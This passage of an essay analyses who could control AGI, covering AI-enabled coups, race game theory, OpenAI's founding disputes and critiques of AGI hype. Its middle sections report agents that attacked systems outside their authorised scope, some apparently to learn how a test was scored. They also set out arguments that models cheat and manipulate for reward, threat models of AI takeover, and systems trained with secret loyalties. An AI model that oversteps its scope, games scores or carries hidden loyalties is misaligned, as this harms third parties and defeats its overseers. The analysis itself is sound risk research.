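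Courts might protect the developer, but they are slow. The California ruling came six months after the ban. If capability doubled every two weeks, a system would improve about 8,000-fold in that time. A government that seized a developer illegally might have finished using the system before a judge ordered it to give the company back.

A developer that sells a model also gives up much of its control over it. The California court found that Anthropic cannot see how the department uses Claude and has no technical means to enforce its contract terms. Its remaining influence comes from training, since a model may refuse a request even if the contract allows it. The D.C. Circuit's majority thought this influence was enough to constrain military operations, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

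### Coups with few human accomplices

Many people would find control of AGI by an elected government more legitimate than control by a company. But some people in that government might use the system to escape the limits on their office. As Dean Ball notes about kings and generals, rulers have always needed the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could remove a coup's need for human accomplices. An ordinary coup can fail because officers refuse to fire on a crowd, officials ignore the new orders or somebody warns the press. AI that can replace those people removes that risk, so a very small group, or one person, might take over even an established democracy.

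A rough calculation shows how strong this protection can be. Suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each has a 5% chance of exposing it, independently of the others. The chance that nobody does is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If obedient AI replaces 90 of them, the chance that the plot stays secret rises to 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. (Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, and people watch what others do before they decide, so the first figure is too low for most plots.)

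Davidson and his co-authors identify three risk factors:

- Singular loyalty. Leaders of a state or an army could replace their staff with AI systems that obey them personally. Human soldiers swear to uphold a constitution and may take the oath seriously.
- Secret loyalty. Someone inside an AI project could train a system to serve him while it appears to serve everyone. Military robots might pass every security test and carry out a coup after the army had deployed them. If such a system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on.
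- Exclusive access. A few people at a company or in government could be the only ones able to use AI that is superhuman at strategy, persuasion, hacking or weapons design. They could use it to gain power step by step until a coup became possible.

The second and third factors favour the company's leaders at least as much as the government, because the insiders who train the system have the best opportunity to tamper with it or keep it to themselves. Katzke and Futerman apply the same argument to a whole country. If superintelligence can defeat foreign armies, the company, project leader or security agency that controls it also has a decisive advantage over everyone else at home.

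Building enough robots to replace an army would still take time. They would need factories, and Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the world's stock of robots would at first take about a year to double. But the plotters don't have to replace the whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. AI could also take over the work of officials and intelligence analysts long before robots could patrol the streets.

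### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to set rules against misuse, train their systems to refuse to help with a coup, audit those systems for secret loyalties, and share their most powerful capabilities with several independent parties. They want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading AI projects, and buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

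Refusal could be very effective. If the training worked nine times out of ten in the example above, the chance of a successful secret plot would fall from 60% to 6%. But the whole effect depends on one piece of training, because copies of the same model would probably all refuse or all comply, whereas a hundred people would decide more independently of each other.

The Pentagon dispute makes this safeguard look politically difficult. A contract for all lawful uses seems to exclude a coup, but someone has to judge whether an order is lawful when it is given. If the official giving the order decides, a plotter will call it lawful. If the AI decides, the supplier has built its own judgement into a military system, which is what Michael complained about. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that, after the D.C. Circuit's decision, the ability to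 manipulate a product before or after delivery might be enough to make a supplier a risk. On that reading, a developer could lose the government's business for training its model to refuse certain orders.

Buying from several suppliers can make a coup harder or easier. Suppose each of three suppliers' systems has an independent 50% chance of going along with a coup. If the plotters need all three, because one runs communications, another logistics and the third weapons, the chance that all three comply is 12.5%. If the plotters need only one, the chance that at least one complies is 87.5%. More suppliers are therefore safer only if the government divides the critical functions among them. The department already had a choice of vendors in February, and Hegseth used it as a reason not to accept one vendor's limits.

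### What the staff can stop

OpenAI's staff once decided who would run the company. On 17 November 2023 its board removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board.

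The board had the legal authority but lost anyway, because the company would have been worth very little without its researchers. But the episode is poor evidence that staff restrain a chief executive, because they used their power to reinstate theirs against the board, whose job was to restrain him. Many also had money at stake, since a planned sale of employees' shares depended on the company's value.

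Staff have sometimes acted against their employers' commercial interest. In March 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, a group of OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic, a direct competitor. They filed it in a personal capacity and gave up much less than they would have in a walkout. The appeals court still ruled for the government.

Both kinds of pressure depend on the company's need for people. In 2023 the company could have lost its ability to do research if its employees had left. Once AI does most of the research, more of that ability lies in the chips and the trained model, which the company keeps when people leave.

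Staff at an AI developer keep some power as long as the research depends on tasks that only people can do, even if those tasks are a small share of the work. If people do only 10% of the research but AI can't do that part, a strike would still stop all of it. Human review of code is currently such a bottleneck at Anthropic. The staff's power could therefore last until quite late and then collapse within months, when AI learns the last few of these tasks. A chief executive who wanted to misuse the system would have reason to wait until then.

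Employees can also leak. One engineer who tells a journalist or a regulator about a secret loyalty may be enough to expose it, even if the company doesn't need that engineer's work, as long as the engineer can see what is going on. Fewer people know about a company's most sensitive work if AI does it, so automation weakens this check as well. Automation would also help a government that nationalised a developer, because the government would no longer have to persuade the researchers to stay.

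### Whether the system would obey anyone

The struggle between chief executives, officials and employees matters only if one of them can command the system. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Aguirre (2025) thinks none of them could. He argues that companies and countries race to build AGI because each equates intelligence with power and considers itself the best steward of that power. He thinks they have misunderstood what they are building, and that AGI "will absorb and seek power rather than grant it".

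Aguirre starts from an unusual definition of AGI as a system that combines high autonomy, generality and intelligence, each at or above the level of the best humans. Such a system pursues its goals without waiting for instructions. Developers train it by rewarding results, so they don't specify how it should behave and can't read its reasoning from the billions of numbers inside it. Aguirre concludes that people could not control a system they can neither understand nor predict.

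He describes two ways the power would move to the system. The system might take it, or people might hand it over because a company that lets AI make its decisions outcompetes one that waits for human approval.

Power could shift to the system without any rebellion. Suppose a developer's AI systems make a million decisions a day, and the chief executive spends 30 seconds on each one he reviews. In an eight-hour day he can review 960, or about one in a thousand. He still has the authority to overrule any of them, but he depends on the AI to tell him which ones matter.

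This argument does not support a conclusion as strong as "inherently uncontrollable". People regularly direct experts they don't fully understand. They check the results and have one expert review another's work. Aguirre's conclusion also depends partly on his definition of AGI, which includes autonomy. He accepts this, and proposes that developers build capable tools that lack at least one of the three properties in his definition. A competitive industry probably would not limit itself to such tools, because customers pay for agents that can work unsupervised.

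Katzke and Futerman make a more limited argument. They take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence, but they argue that the likelihood is higher if superintelligence is powerful enough to be worth racing for.

They argue that control could fail because the system would have to pursue goals by itself to give its owner a military advantage. The developer must specify those goals adequately, and even then training may instil slightly different ones. Even a seemingly harmless mistake can be dangerous, because more power helps with almost any goal, so a capable system may seek it. If that system can defeat the world's armies, it can also defeat the army of the country that built it.

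They also argue that the very rapid progress behind a decisive advantage would leave little time to develop ways to control the system. If capability doubles every two weeks, the system becomes about 400 times as capable during the four months it might take to develop and test a safety method. A rival four months behind would face the same gap. A developer that gains its lead this way therefore also gets ahead of its own safety methods, unless they work on systems far more capable than the ones it tested them on.

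AI could also speed up research on control. But the developer would then rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, and a race gives it a reason to use those systems to make the next model more capable instead.

### Agents that exceeded their instructions

In several cases reported in 2026, AI agents did things nobody had authorised. METR reported in August that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during what should have been an isolated test. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

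The UK's AI Security Institute measured how often models attacked targets outside their assignment in simulations. With some safeguards switched off, an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, as The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. The older model may have tried just as often but failed more often, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the newer one is less obedient.

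OpenAI shelved its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before a planned October release because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). OpenAI's willingness to give up sales over this is some reassurance about the company, but not about the system. The company detected the problem during testing and still had the power to withhold the model.

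These agents pursued an assigned task, or a good score on it, by means their developers had not permitted, but none of them tried to take over a country or a company. People disagree about whether the unpermitted behavior is a fault that engineers will fix or an early form of something much worse.

Paul Christiano takes the second view. He helped invent training models on human feedback, the technique that made ChatGPT possible, and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He gave three lectures in November 2026, speaking only for himself, and published them with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, who wrote an introduction. Christiano thinks there is a high risk that AI takes over within three years, and some risk within six to twelve months. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems decide what happens on Earth and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as an ordinary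 citizen against the US military.

Christiano argues that when developers reward models for high scores in training, they get models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He argues that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would, with two important differences in that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and did not aim to take over completely.

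The comparison shows that agents can coordinate and break into systems without anyone wanting them to. It is much weaker evidence about whether agents would try to take power, because the two missing elements are the ones that turn a rule-breaking agent into one that seizes power. Christiano answers that an agent pursuing a high score may eventually notice that people are preventing it from getting one, and he thinks the conflict is already escalating.

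He also acknowledges that his estimates are subjective. If developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He hopes precautions will make it much lower, but he thinks it would remain exceptionally high with realistic policies. He says no quantitative model or comparable set of past events can supply the number, and that others might reasonably say 10% or 90%.

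Christiano's scenario also counts against the ring argument because, if he is right, a developer might lose control of its AI without ever having had a decisive advantage over other people. Years ago he doubted that one project would leap ahead of the rest, and his lectures describe a swarm of perhaps billions of agents. Such a swarm could escape from a developer whose lead was small.

### If the system does obey

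Alignment, the effort to make AI do what its makers intend, may succeed well enough to give somebody an obedient superintelligence. Developers have a commercial reason to work on it, since few customers want an agent that attacks a third party while doing its job. They can also run thousands of tests, use one model to monitor another, and withhold any model that fails. Obedience is a more modest goal than good character, because a system doesn't need a correct view of ethics to reliably do what its user says and stop when told to.

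Commercial pressure works best on faults that people can see. Suppose a developer trains ten models, five of which would disobey when it mattered, and its tests catch four of those. Six models pass, including one that would disobey, and that one is probably the best at hiding it. A developer that needed to trust its system with an army would want a failure rate much lower than one in six, and would have trouble measuring the rate.

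If obedience is achievable, the objections about loss of control lose most of their force, and the question of which humans give the orders becomes urgent again. An AI that does whatever its user says is exactly what the plotter in *AI-Enabled Coups* needs. It would serve a chief executive, a president or a thief with a stolen copy equally well. Progress on obedience alone could therefore reduce the risk from the system and increase the risk from its owner. (The effect of such power on its owner's character is a further worry.)

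Katzke and Futerman conclude that controlling a superintelligence is only part of the problem. They think it would also need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, for the same reason we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. They doubt that developers could work out these principles during a secret race, and they suspect that no effective limits on such a system may exist, in which case the best available outcome might be an enlightened despot.

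A system that refuses some of its owner's orders gives that owner less power than the ring would, but it also gives power to whoever decides which orders it refuses. At present that is mostly the developer, and the Pentagon has shown how a government may react when it disagrees with the developer's decisions. A legislature could decide instead, and courts could settle unclear cases, but the only court rulings so far concern contracts, and they conflict.

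## What the prospect of such power does to those who seek it

Nobody has the power described in the ring argument, and perhaps nobody ever will, but developers and governments already act on the prospect of it. If they believe that winning would bring a decisive advantage, they may sacrifice a great deal to get there first, even if the real advantage is quite ordinary.

### A race for a prize that may not exist

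A simple game, with numbers chosen only for illustration, shows how this can happen. Two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 50. Racing creates a risk of catastrophe, in which each developer loses 100 whether or not it raced. The risk is 20% if one races and 30% if both do. A lone racer always wins, and if both race, they are equally likely to win.

Suppose the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. Against a rival that holds back, racing is worth

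0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60,

which is better than 50. Against a rival that races, racing is worth 0.7 × 50 − 0.3 × 100 = 5. Holding back is worth −20, because the rival takes the prize and the risk remains. Racing is better in both cases, so both developers race, and each expects 5 when it could have had 50.

Now suppose the winner gets 60 and the loser 40. Holding back is then worth more than racing whether the rival holds back (50 versus 28) or races (12 versus 5), so both developers hold back.

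If both developers race, each expects 5 in either version, because the two prizes total 100 in both. If they race because they believe the first version, but the second is true, each gives up 45 pursuing a prize that does not exist.

One developer that believes in such power can be enough to start a race. If the winner's share is between about 69 and 87.5, each developer does best to copy the other. At 80, for example, a developer that would never have started a race will still join one if its rival races, because it gets 5 by racing and −4 by holding back.

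Whether a developer races depends heavily on how much it expects to keep if it loses. A developer that expects to end up a few months behind, with paying customers and a government that still has its nuclear deterrent, has much less reason to race than one that expects to lose everything.

### Two models of the race

Katzke and Futerman think the race between states is a *trust dilemma*. Each state prefers mutual restraint, because even the leading state risks war, loss of control over its system and the end of its democracy. A state will race only if it expects the other to race.

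We can represent these dangers in the game by raising the loss in a catastrophe from 100 to 200. The table compares this version with the first two.

| Version | Race, rival holds back | Hold back, rival holds back | Race, rival races | Hold back, rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner 100, loser 0 | 60 | 50 | 5 | −20 | Both race |
| Winner 60, loser 40 | 28 | 50 | 5 | 12 | Both hold back |
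| Winner 100, loser 0, catastrophe costs 200 | 40 | 50 | −25 | −40 | Each copies the other |

In the last version, a developer should hold back if it is more than 60% confident that its rival will too. Inspections could provide that confidence. Katzke and Futerman think inspections are feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. This seems optimistic, because Anthropic uses much the same models to serve customers and to do its research, and a software intelligence explosion could happen on chips that were already running.

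Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result. He models a race already under way, in which each player decides when to deploy AGI. Assuming that the player who comes second gets roughly nothing and that a catastrophe would hurt both equally, he finds that the size of the catastrophe has no effect on the decision.

The game gives the same result if the risk of catastrophe is 20% no matter how many developers race. Suppose a catastrophe means a loss of D. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.8 × 50 − 0.2D and holding back is worth −0.2D, so racing is better by 40 however large D is. If D is 1,000, both developers race and each expects −160, because holding back would mean −200. Tan calls the conditions in which rational players deploy despite an expected loss the "suicide region", and finds that it grows as the catastrophe gets worse.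 He also concludes that smaller disasters would not scare the players into stopping.

The cancellation happens only if a second racer adds no risk. In the original game it adds ten percentage points, so if the catastrophe is bad enough (D above 350), a developer should hold back even if its rival races. A second racer probably does add some risk, since it leaves both developers less time for safety work and creates another system that could go wrong.

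Tan contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. He explains that they model the choice before a race begins. The game with a constant 20% risk is consistent with both papers. If D is above 150, neither developer has a reason to start racing when both are holding back, or to stop when both are already racing, so it is much easier to prevent a race than to end one.

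Tan proposes to change the payoffs. Liability would make unsafe deployment more expensive, and prize-sharing would make being first less important, as in the game where the loser gets 40. In his model, liability has to reach 2D, because each of the two players counts only its own loss. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, but Tan thinks the threat would still deter developers, who can't know beforehand whether an accident would be survivable. A harder problem is that a winner powerful enough to dominate everyone could refuse to share the prize.

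Neither model is evidence that the first to achieve AGI would gain decisive dominance. Katzke and Futerman openly assume it. Tan states that it will happen, and his result depends on that claim.

### What OpenAI's founders feared

OpenAI began with similar reasoning. On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first (*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*).

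In July 2017 co-founder Ilya Sutskever listed what OpenAI needed, including "an overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's chips. OpenAI (2024) published his email as part of its case against Musk. Nine days after Sutskever's email, Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and warned that the Chinese would do whatever it took to obtain OpenAI's work. Co-founder Greg Brockman replied that the non-profit should become a company with its own hardware and later a government project, at a date he marked with question marks.

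The founders then fell out over who would control the company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. On 20 September, Brockman and Sutskever wrote to him and Altman that the proposed structure could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" (quoted by Futurism). They reminded Musk that he feared Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, would create an "AGI dictatorship", and said they should therefore not create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself (*OpenAI Email Archives*).

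They distrusted Altman too. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports that they asked him whether AGI was truly his primary motivation and how it connected to his political goals. Musk replied that afternoon that he'd had enough (Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He left the board in 2018 and launched a competitor, xAI, in 2023.

Musk later sued OpenAI for abandoning its non-profit mission, and the trial in spring 2026 added details. Brockman had wondered in his journal whether OpenAI wanted to be "the people who bring elon to control of the AGI", but he also noted Musk's fame, resources and intelligence (Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*). Altman testified that Musk said he wanted control only at first but would not commit to that in a contract. Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reports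 that when Musk was asked what would happen to that control when he died, he said something about passing it to his children. Musk testified that he was OpenAI's biggest backer and thought his share should reflect that.

In the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, each side accused the other of seeking control of AGI. Musk's lawyers paid the computer scientist Stuart Russell $5,000 an hour to testify as an expert witness. Russell told the court that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big and growing advantage, and that the "winner-take-all" struggle was a threat to humanity. The judge remarked that Musk was building a company in the same field despite the risks he described (Jamaica Gleaner's *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026)).

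On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not consider the allegations themselves, and Musk said he would appeal (The Decoder). The jury deliberated for less than two hours, according to AP's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026).

Founders of ordinary start-ups also fight over shares and titles, so the quarrel alone doesn't show that AGI makes people behave badly. The founders' stated reasons are better evidence. They feared that someone else would win, first Hassabis and then each other, and a person with that fear can seek power and regard it as self-defence. The result was more competitors, including Anthropic, founded by seven former leaders of OpenAI, and Musk's xAI. That makes a monopoly less likely, but also makes it harder for everyone to agree to slow down.

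### The president and the developers in September 2026

An opinion piece in Common Dreams recounts how two American views of the race clashed in September 2026. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. He promised independent auditors the same permanent access to Anthropic's systems that its employees have, and asked competitors to do the same. Altman agreed within an hour, and Musk wrote "Dario is right".

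The next day, a reporter at a golf tournament in Ireland asked President Trump whether the industry should slow down or accept stricter rules. He replied that America was ahead of China and should stay ahead: "Whoever wins AI wins." A day later he said that the only control AI needed was a strong, smart president. Vice President Vance called the companies' requests for regulation a Trojan horse.

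The developers behaved roughly as the trust dilemma predicts. People who would rather slow down together, but don't trust each other, have good reason to want outsiders to check that everyone complies. But a company can agree on social media without giving anything up, and one near the lead may also gain from rules that hold back its competitors. Vance's suspicion is therefore not absurd, though it would be odd for companies that only wanted protection from competition to ask for permanent auditors.

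Trump was thinking about a different rival, China. If that contest is winner-takes-all, a slowdown by every American developer is still unilateral restraint, worth −20 in the first game. An executive order of November 2025 similarly describes a race for global technological dominance and compares the task to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. Even if American companies learned to trust each other, their government might not let them stop.

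### What is wrong with a benevolent winner

*AI centralization and the one ring*, which Owen Cotton-Barratt posted on 13 September 2024, lists reasons to worry even if whoever wins the race to AGI means well. The list is deliberately one-sided. A single project might be unavoidable, or even the best option if many developers can't agree on safety standards. But Cotton-Barratt thinks people who seek power for good ends seldom imagine themselves abusing it, and he would trust them more if they took the objections seriously.

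One objection is that such a project wrongs everyone else simply by gaining the power to take over the world, because it suddenly deprives other people and countries of their say, even if they later like the result. Cotton-Barratt contrasts this with persuading people or selling them things, which leaves them free to refuse. A coalition of countries would be better, but it would still need its citizens' consent, which would be hard to get early in a fast takeoff.

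He also argues that an all-powerful project would dominate people even if it treated them kindly. He draws on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea that people are free only if they don't live at someone else's mercy. By this standard, a slave with a kind master isn't free, because the master can change his mind.

The project could also do less good than it intended, because an all-powerful project, unlike a company with competitors, does not have to find out what its customers want. It would have a reason to postpone handing power back, since keeping power leaves more options open.

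Cotton-Barratt argues that power corrupts by removing social pressure. People behave well partly because others reward good behavior and punish bad behavior. Since people can partly tell when others are pretending, it's often easier to become decent than to fake it. Someone with overwhelming power no longer needs anyone's approval, and hears less criticism because people are afraid to give it. Ruthless people are also more likely to reach such a position and may excuse each step along the way. This explanation is plausible, but Cotton-Barratt presents it as his own view and cites no studies.

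He thinks having several leading projects would help a good deal, because they would have to compete for customers, which would give the rest of the world access to strong AI and some bargaining power. People could demand proof that a system has no secret loyalty to its maker, and the other projects could punish one that behaved badly. But a few projects could collude, and power would still be very concentrated. If one project trained the best model and licensed it to many companies, whoever controlled the licences would control everything.

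Having several AGI projects also brings back the race between them. It makes that race less dangerous only if the projects that fall behind keep enough to make losing tolerable.

### The case for a single ruler

Some people conclude instead that one person with an obedient superintelligence might be safer than many. They argue that the tyrants of the past are a poor guide because their power was never secure. Kings risked torture and death if they fell, they needed their subjects' labour, and their advisers lied to them, so many of their victims died from their rulers' greed or incompetence rather than cruelty. A ruler with a loyal superintelligence would have no rivals to fear and no need of anyone's labour, and could find out the truth by asking. Generosity would require almost no sacrifice. Since most people wish others well more than they wish them ill, the ruler might be kind from the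 start and grow wiser over the centuries.

The other half of the case is that the risk grows with the number of owners. Suppose 1% of people would use superintelligence to destroy or enslave everyone else. With one owner, the risk is 1%. If ten people each have a system that can do it, and nobody can stop them, the risk is almost 10%. With a hundred owners, it is 63%. To prevent this, somebody would have to watch everyone, which concentrates power again. Supporters limit this argument to AI that could threaten humanity as a whole, and some of them would prefer not to build such systems yet.

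The risk depends largely on whether the owners can stop each other. If the others stop a malicious owner 95% of the time, the risk falls from 1% with one owner to 0.5% with ten, but rises to about 5% with a hundred. Three owners are safer than one if the others can stop an attack more than two thirds of the time. Critics of concentration expect defences to keep up with attacks, for example because other people's AI could cure an artificial virus. They may be right about drones and hacking, but a single weapon without a defence would prove them wrong.

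The critics also read history differently. King Leopold II of Belgium treated Belgians well and the Congolese horribly, which suggests that abuse grows with the difference in power. The usual reply is that Leopold abused the Congolese because he wanted rubber, whereas a ruler with AGI would need nothing from anyone. But a ruler who doesn't need people may also stop caring what happens to them. The United States did not need Native Americans' labour, and it still drove them off their land.

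The ruler might not get honest advice either. Powerful people often prefer advisers who agree with them, and the Pentagon's demands on Anthropic suggest that governments don't want AI that questions their orders. Comfort may also make people complacent, and a three-year-old who got every wish from a machine probably wouldn't grow into a wise adult.

The case for a single ruler is weakest in its assumption that the ruler would be secure. Its supporters expect someone with nothing to fear to behave well, and they concede that competition for power makes people worse. But a leader in AI would probably spend years facing nuclear-armed rivals and relying on foreign suppliers and staff who might leak. During those years the ruler would be much like the insecure tyrants of the past, and would make the decisions that shape everything afterwards.

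The argument also doesn't refute Cotton-Barratt's point about domination, because even if the ruler became a saint, everyone else would still depend on the ruler's goodwill.

### Who benefits from the belief

Other critics reject the whole discussion because it serves the companies that sell AI. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". If AGI will solve climate change, for instance, nobody has to worry about emissions from data centres. The promise that AGI is close also attracts the investment that large models need. Warnings of catastrophe have a similar effect, the institute argues, because they make the products look all-powerful and encourage an arms race with China. The institute points to the 1980s, when the American government spent a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, partly out of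 fear of Japan. The programme is now widely considered a failure.

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, a December 2025 essay in Noema, James O'Sullivan calls the executives' forecasts "politics masked as predictions". He argues that by warning of a dangerous technology while building it, they present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation. Each company justifies its speed by pointing to less careful competitors. Meanwhile the public pays less attention to present harms, such as software that monitors warehouse workers' every move.

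O'Sullivan also describes how people make AGI seem inevitable. Since the middle of the last century, they have kept predicting human-level AI within a couple of decades, which is soon enough to justify spending now but too far off for forecasters to be held to account. Money and researchers then move towards AGI and away from other kinds of AI, and the prediction starts to come true because people believed it.

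A motive for making a claim makes the claim less useful as evidence, but doesn't show that it's false. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from the fear of fire, but fire is still a real danger. Suppose executives would call AGI decisive with 90% probability if it were and 80% if it weren't. Someone who thought the claim 20% likely before hearing them should then raise that estimate to only about 22%. What the executives say should barely change the estimate, but their motive is no reason to lower it below 20%.

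The claim has also been made by people with no commercial interest in it. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Bostrom wrote about singletons ten years before OpenAI was founded. Arguments and measurements from such people need to be answered on their merits. The AI Now Institute does offer some evidence, a survey from early 2025 in which 76% of AI researchers doubted that scaling up existing methods would produce AGI. But that survey is old for this field, and it concerns whether AGI will arrive rather than how much power it would bring.

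Companies don't always gain from grand claims. One that announced it was close to a world-dominating weapon would invite the government to seize it. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, where false statements can have legal consequences, that AI models may become harder to tell apart. This partly supports the critics, since it suggests companies describe their prospects more soberly when they can be held accountable for what they say.

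The critique is much stronger on the effects of the belief than on its truth. O'Sullivan says talk of an arms race makes restraint look unpatriotic, and Trump's answer at the golf course is a good example. O'Sullivan's account of a self-fulfilling prediction also resembles the first game, in which two developers race because both believe in the prize.

O'Sullivan wants citizens to decide what kinds of AI to build. His suggestions include public ownership of some computing power, proof of safety before deployment and international limits on the most dangerous research. He says none of this depends on whether superintelligence arrives. Someone who firmly believes in the ring of power could support the safety requirement and the international limits precisely because they expect superintelligence to arrive.
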